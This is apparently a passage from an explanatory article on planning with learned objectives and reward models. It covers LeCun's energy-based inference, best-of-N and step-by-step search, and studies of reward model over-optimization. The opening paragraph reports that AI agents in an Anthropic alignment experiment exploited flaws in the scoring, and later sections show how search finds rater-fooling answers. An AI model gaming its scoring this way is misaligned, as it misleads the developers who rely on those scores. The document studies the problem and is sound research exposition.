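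But Anthropic found that the agents sometimes exploited flaws in the scoring in ways the researchers hadn't expected. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results also vanished in production. The agents could use an evaluation server to see how well each attempt worked. Burns and colleagues likewise checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half the language tasks for the final test. People supervising a model on work they can't judge would have no such answers to check against.

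## Using a learned objective to plan answers

A developer can also use a reward model's scores to search for a good answer when a user asks a question, without training the language model further. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for this in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said a reward model is very similar to the objective a planning system needs, except that it's "used for fine-tuning your system". He thought planning with it would be much more efficient.

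### Why LeCun wants models to plan

A language model does the same amount of computation for every token it writes. It can correctly answer "Yes" when asked whether 2,147,483,647 is prime with hardly any more computation than when asked whether 7 is prime. LeCun takes this as a sign that the model's reasoning is very primitive, since people spend more time on harder problems. He compares the model to an experienced driver who steers without thinking, and wants a system that works more like a chess player who considers several moves before choosing one.

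He also doubts that fine-tuning can prepare a model for every request. Developers might collect good answers for 80% of what people ask, but the remaining requests are too varied for any dataset to cover. His other argument is the calculation about accumulating errors, which rests on assumptions that don't fit text very well.

A learned objective might be useful for more requests than the demonstrations cover, because judging an answer is often easier than writing one. But a reward model also has a training set, and its scores are probably least reliable for unusual requests. Planning helps with an unfamiliar question only if the objective can still tell good answers to it from bad ones.

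### Improving an answer by gradient descent

LeCun calls his objective an energy function. It takes a prompt and a proposed answer and returns a number that is zero for a good answer and larger for a bad one. A reward model also scores a proposed answer to a prompt, but it gives better answers higher scores.

The obvious way to use such a function is to write many answers and keep the one with the lowest energy. LeCun proposes something else:

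1. A neural network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, called a representation, and makes a first guess at the representation of a good answer.
2. The energy function scores this guess.
3. The program follows the gradient of the energy, adjusting all the numbers to lower it.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the energy stops falling.
5. A simple language model turns the finished representation into text.

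SFT applies the same kind of gradient to the model's parameters, whereas here the parameters stay fixed and the program adjusts only the answer.

Suppose that just two numbers represent an email to a landlord, one for how firm it is and one for how long it is. The energy is (firmness − 3)² + (length − 1)², so the best email has a firmness of 3 and a length of 1. If the program starts at zero and subtracts a quarter of the gradient each time, it gets close within three steps:

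| Step | Firmness | Length | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.88 | 0.16 |

LeCun calls sampling many answers and selecting the best "incredibly wasteful", because the language model has to run in full for every candidate. If it writes a suitable answer once in a million attempts, the program will need about a million attempts on average to find one. He claims that following a gradient is more efficient, because it can improve every number in the representation at once.

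Gradients only help if the energy changes smoothly, and text can't change smoothly because no token lies halfway between "legal" and "illegal". LeCun therefore moves the search from words to representations. The last step then has to put the representation into words accurately, or the user will get a different answer from the one the program chose.

The energy function also needs training. A reward model learns by comparing better and worse answers to the same prompt. LeCun warned in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) that this kind of training raises the energy only where there are bad examples, and that the number of examples needed may grow exponentially with the size of the representation. A gradient search could therefore move toward a bad answer that resembles none of the examples and still has low energy. He prefers training methods that limit how much of the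 space can have low energy, so that lowering it for good answers raises it elsewhere. His paper proposes future systems and reports no experiments.

### Planning when actions have consequences

An email asking a landlord to return a deposit can be polite and accurate and still fail. To plan an email that gets the deposit back, a system has to predict how the landlord will respond. LeCun's design therefore includes a world model, which predicts what would happen next given the current situation and a possible action.

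The system proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the situation after each one. A cost function C then scores every predicted situation s_t, and the scores add up to the energy of the whole plan:

F = Σ_t C(s_t)

The system changes the actions to lower this total, by gradient descent or another search method. It carries out only the first action or the first few, observes what happened, and plans again. If the landlord replies with photos of a large hole in the wall, the rest of the old plan no longer matters. Engineers have controlled machines this way since the 1950s, but LeCun wants the system to learn the world model instead of having engineers write it.

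Part of his cost function is fixed, such as a penalty for a robot that is running out of power. Another part, the critic, learns to predict future costs. He insists that learning must not change the fixed part, so that the system can't drift toward bad behavior. This would be hard to do for a chat assistant, because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. A reward model would have to score the answers instead, and its mistakes would become part of the goal.

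LeCun also admits that this kind of planning is "onerous", because the world model has to run many times for each decision. He suggests planning a task carefully at first and then training a faster network to reproduce the planned actions, which is imitation learning with the planner as the expert. Rejection sampling trains language models in much the same way.

A team at Meta that included LeCun tested planning with a learned world model on robot arms in 2025. Their system, V-JEPA 2, had learned from more than a million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It worked in two laboratories without any training data from either. The researchers gave it photographs of the goal and of stages along the way, and it searched for movements whose predicted result was closest to each photograph in turn. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts,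 and did the same with a box in 65%. Octo, a robot model trained by imitation, succeeded in 15% and 10%.

The two systems differed in more than their use of planning, so the comparison doesn't show how much planning contributed. V-JEPA 2 also needed about 16 seconds to plan each movement. It searched without gradients by sampling many possible movements, keeping the best and sampling again near them. This is closer to the method LeCun considers wasteful for text. Sampling is more practical for a robot arm because seven numbers are enough to describe a movement, whereas an answer may contain hundreds of tokens.

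### Best-of-N and step-by-step search

For text, developers mostly search by sampling. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert calls best-of-N the simplest possible method that uses a reward model. It needs neither gradients nor access to the language model's parameters, so the judge can also be an ordinary program.

For WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues generated several answers to each question and used a reward model to choose the best. People preferred the best of 64 answers from the largest fine-tuned model to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. When the team instead used the reward model for reinforcement learning, people preferred the resulting model's answers to those single answers 58% of the time. So the search worked better than further training, though it required generating 64 answers per question instead of one.

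The chosen answers also won 56% of comparisons with answers by the people who had written the demonstrations. This shows that search can make a model's answers slightly better than those of the people it imitates, though a person's best answer out of 64 would presumably also be better than their first.

Best-of-N can reject an answer only after generating all of it. A step-by-step search saves computation by scoring partial answers and continuing only the promising ones. This search needs a process reward model, which is trained on labels for individual steps. Lambert describes a version with three labels: −1 for an incorrect step, 0 for a neutral one and +1 for a correct one.

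Suppose a math solution has five steps, and the language model gets each one right half the time. A complete attempt succeeds once in 32 tries. With a perfect judge, the two methods compare like this:

| Method | Steps written | Chance of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 3% |
| Best of 32 complete attempts | 160 | 64% |
| Four candidates for each step | 20 | 72% |
| Eight candidates for each step | 40 | 98% |

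Step-by-step search gets better results here with an eighth as much generated text as best-of-32, or a quarter as much in the last row. But it relies on the judge five times instead of once. If the judge chooses a correct step only 90% of the time, the chance of a correct solution is at most 59%, however many candidates the program tries. The judge may also reject an odd first step that would have led to an elegant proof. A program can reduce this risk by keeping several partial solutions, but this takes more computation.

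### Where each method does its work

SFT and reinforcement learning store behavior in the parameters, so the developer trains the model once and each answer then takes the usual amount of computation. A planning method runs a new search for every prompt and discards the result unless the developer saves it as training data.

| Method | What the program adjusts or chooses for a new prompt | Work for each answer |
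|---|---|---|
| SFT or reinforcement learning | Nothing beyond the usual choice of tokens | One answer |
| Best-of-N | One of N finished answers | N answers and N scores |
| Step-by-step search | The next step of the answer | Several candidates and scores for every step |
| Gradient-based inference | The representation of the answer | Many energy and gradient calculations, then one answer |

Whether planning is more efficient depends on how many questions the system will answer. Suppose reinforcement learning takes as much computation as writing 3 million answers, and best-of-16 gives equally good results. Best-of-16 needs 15 extra answers per question, so it takes less total computation until the system has answered 200,000 questions, and more after that. A popular assistant would pass that number quickly, while a system for designing bridges might never reach it.

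Gradient-based inference could change this calculation if it found good answers in a few steps. LeCun gives reasons to expect that it would find them that quickly, but reports no measurements for text.

### Three answers and one mistake

This example shows how strongly each method depends on the scores. Suppose a language model can give only three answers to a prompt: A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. The reward model scores them 1, 2 and 4.

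If the program simply samples an answer, the average score is

0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6

With best-of-4, the program returns A only if all four samples are A, which happens 13% of the time (0.6⁴). It returns C if at least one sample is C, which happens 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). Otherwise it returns B. The average score rises to 2.56.

Fine-tuning against the reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, gives new probabilities that follow this rule if training works perfectly:

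p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here r is the score and β is the weight of the penalty. With β = 1, the three answers get weights of 0.6e¹, 0.3e² and 0.1e⁴, or about 1.63, 2.22 and 5.46. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 18%, 24% and 59%, for an average score of 3.00. A full search always returns C, which scores 4.

Now suppose that C is a confident false claim that fooled the raters, and is really worth nothing. The scores for A and B are correct:

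| Method | How often it gives C | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling one answer | 10% | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Best-of-4 | 34% | 2.56 | 1.18 |
| Fine-tuning with β = 1 | 59% | 3.00 | 0.65 |
| Full search | 100% | 4.00 | 0 |

Now the better a method is at finding high scores, the worse its answers are, even though the reward model scores two of the three answers correctly and those two make up 90% of what the language model writes.

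A little search would still have helped. Best-of-2 often replaces A with B, and it meets C only 19% of the time:

| Number of samples | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 2.56 | 1.18 |
| 8 | 3.12 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 3.63 | 0.37 |

The score keeps rising, while the true value rises slightly and then falls. A developer who watched only the scores would see steady progress.

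If the reward model is right about C, the true values equal the scores, and a full search gives an answer worth 4 where sampling gives 1.6. SFT copies how often the annotators choose each answer, so it can't find this improvement if they rarely think of C. For the same reason, it doesn't push the model toward C when the reward model overrates C.

### Measuring over-optimization

Measuring how true quality changes during a search would require people to judge a huge number of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then searched for answers that the smaller models scored highly and used the gold model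 to score those answers.

The language models in these experiments had gone through SFT on InstructGPT's demonstrations. As the search went further, the gold score rose at first and later fell, both with best-of-N and with reinforcement learning. The researchers measured how far each search had moved from the original model with d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-N, the divergence depends only on the number of samples:

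KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The gold score then followed a simple formula:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α describes the early improvement and β the later damage (this β is not the penalty weight above). The score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, the formula gives:

| N | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.83 |
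| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

In this example, most of the improvement comes from the first 16 samples. Going from 16 to 64 adds almost nothing, and going much further undoes the gain. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers found a slightly different formula, d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model for the same gain. But at equal scores from the smaller reward model, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Both methods search for high scores and can over-optimize, but these results don't show that planning is more prone to this than fine-tuning is.

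### Why true quality falls

Random errors in the scores explain part of the problem. If a program picks the highest of many scores, it will tend to pick an answer whose score is too high by luck. Suppose the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution around zero. Then the expected true value of an answer with score s is

s × Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, an answer with a score of 4 is worth 2 on average. The user gets a worse answer than the score suggests, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average, so errors of this kind can't explain a decline.

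Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. That works for ordinary answers, but a search can find answers so long that the extra length doesn't help. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better. LeCun's warning about gaps between bad examples concerns the same danger.

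Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the damage. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing useful. Training four times on the same comparisons didn't raise the gold score, while using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but didn't over-optimize any sooner.

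They also tested the penalty that InstructGPT used to keep the model close to the SFT model during reinforcement learning. The penalty worked like stopping training early, in that the model moved less but its gold score at any given distance did not improve. The researchers caution that this result could depend on their settings.

Using a gold model leaves out the mistakes that human raters make. In the three-answer example, C fooled the raters, so a reward model that copied them perfectly would still give C a 4.

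### How far to search

More comparisons should make it safe to search further, but the gains grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive this rule for the best possible improvement:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K sets the limit, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The developer wastes information in the comparisons if K is too small, and the search starts to exploit errors if K is too large.

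M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers, and they give no information about the quality of any others. If quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of 2M answers is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) better than average, which explains the logarithm. This limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, an increase of less than 40% for a thousand times as much data.

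Aouad and colleagues tested the rule in a larger version of the earlier experiment. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the number of samples that gave the best gold score. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these best scores, compared with 57.1% for M itself.

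The exact formula is less certain than these figures suggest, since plain log M explained 99.0% for the same reward model. The two formulas were easier to tell apart with the larger reward models. Under either formula, returns diminish quickly. The pattern also held when the researchers randomly reversed about a third of the preferences, although the fit was slightly worse.

Developers can't copy the procedure directly, because it finds the best number of samples using scores from a gold model, which they don't have. They would need people to compare answers from, say, best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64, and then use the smallest number of samples that does about as well as the others. The researchers haven't yet tested their rule with human preferences.

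Theory also gives a warning about using too many samples. A proof in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case where best-of-N falls short of the best available answers by at least

0.95 × ε√(N/32)

where ε measures the reward model's error. In that case, one costly answer has a probability of at least 3/N per sample, so it appears among the N samples at least 95% of the time. If ε is 0.05, the shortfall is at least 0.07 with 64 samples and 0.27 with 1,024. This is a case designed to be difficult, so an ordinary prompt may do much better. But it rules out any general promise that more samples are safe when the reward model is slightly wrong.

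One remedy is to treat uncertain scores pessimistically, by training several reward models and using the lowest score that any of them gives an answer. Suppose three reward models agree on A and B but give C scores of 4, 1 and 1. C then counts as 1, and a full search returns B, which is worth 2. Aouad and colleagues mention both pessimistic adjustments and groups of reward models as ways to reduce over-optimization. But if all three reward models learned from raters who liked C, they will probably all give it a 4.

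Another remedy is to collect new comparisons during training, so that raters see the strange answers the search has found. Gao and colleagues calculated that, for reinforcement learning under simplified assumptions, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the gold score. The first few rounds therefore help most. Raters who see C for a second time may also check its claim.

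### Changing the goal

Planning has an advantage when the developer's goals change. Suppose the developer discovers that C is false and lowers its score to zero. A full search returns B for the next user, but the fine-tuned model still gives C 59% of the time until the developer trains it again. With SFT, the developer would have to find and replace the bad demonstrations before retraining.

The same flexibility would let one model serve customers with different rules. A law firm could add a penalty for unsupported legal claims, while a novelist could leave it out. LeCun suggests adding safety rules to the objective as well, with a minimum set for everyone and more for each community. In his 2022 paper, he argues that defining an objective is simpler and more robust than programming a behavior for every situation. This argument compares planning with hand-written rules, so it doesn't show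 that planning is better than imitation.

A rule added to the objective works only as well as the program that checks it. A penalty for the word "illegal" would be easy to write, but a search for high-scoring answers would quickly find ones that say "against the law" instead. An annotator who understands why the claim is wrong would avoid both phrases without a separate rule for each.

### Does long reasoning count as planning?

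Many current models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, which weakens LeCun's argument about computation. The computation per token is still constant, but a model can use more in total on harder questions by writing more tokens. It can answer the question about 7 immediately and write 10,000 tokens to test whether 2,147,483,647 is prime.

Some of this reasoning looks like a search. Suppose the model has to make 24 from the cards 8, 3, 2 and 2. It might propose (8 + 3 + 2) × 2, check it against the goal, find that it makes 26, and replace it with 8 × 3 × 2 ÷ 2.

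By LeCun's definition, though, planning means optimizing an explicit objective while answering. An ordinary reasoning model has no separate function that scores its ideas. Training has made habits such as checking a result or starting again more likely, and the model applies them one token at a time. Developers can change the goal by changing the prompt, but they can't replace the objective as they could in a planning system. For example, a program scored DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers during training, but the finished model reasons without that program.

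In the card game, the model can check the total itself, so it hardly needs a separate judge. When it writes an email to a landlord and then judges its own draft, it may miss the same mistake both times. A separate reward model might catch the mistake, but a search can also find bad answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A developer can combine the approaches by having the model reason its way to several answers and using a reward model to choose one. This is planning in LeCun's sense, although it uses the generate-and-select method he dislikes.

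LeCun predicted in the interview that within a few years many systems would be able to plan their answers, and that their design would be extremely different from that of existing language models. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3 work through a problem before answering, which at least resembles the planning he had in mind, but they still produce their reasoning one token at a time. His prediction about design was therefore wrong for these models, though his method could still prove more efficient. To test this, researchers would have to give a reasoning model and a gradient-based planner the same questions and the same amount of computation, and have people judge the answers without relying on the planner's objective.
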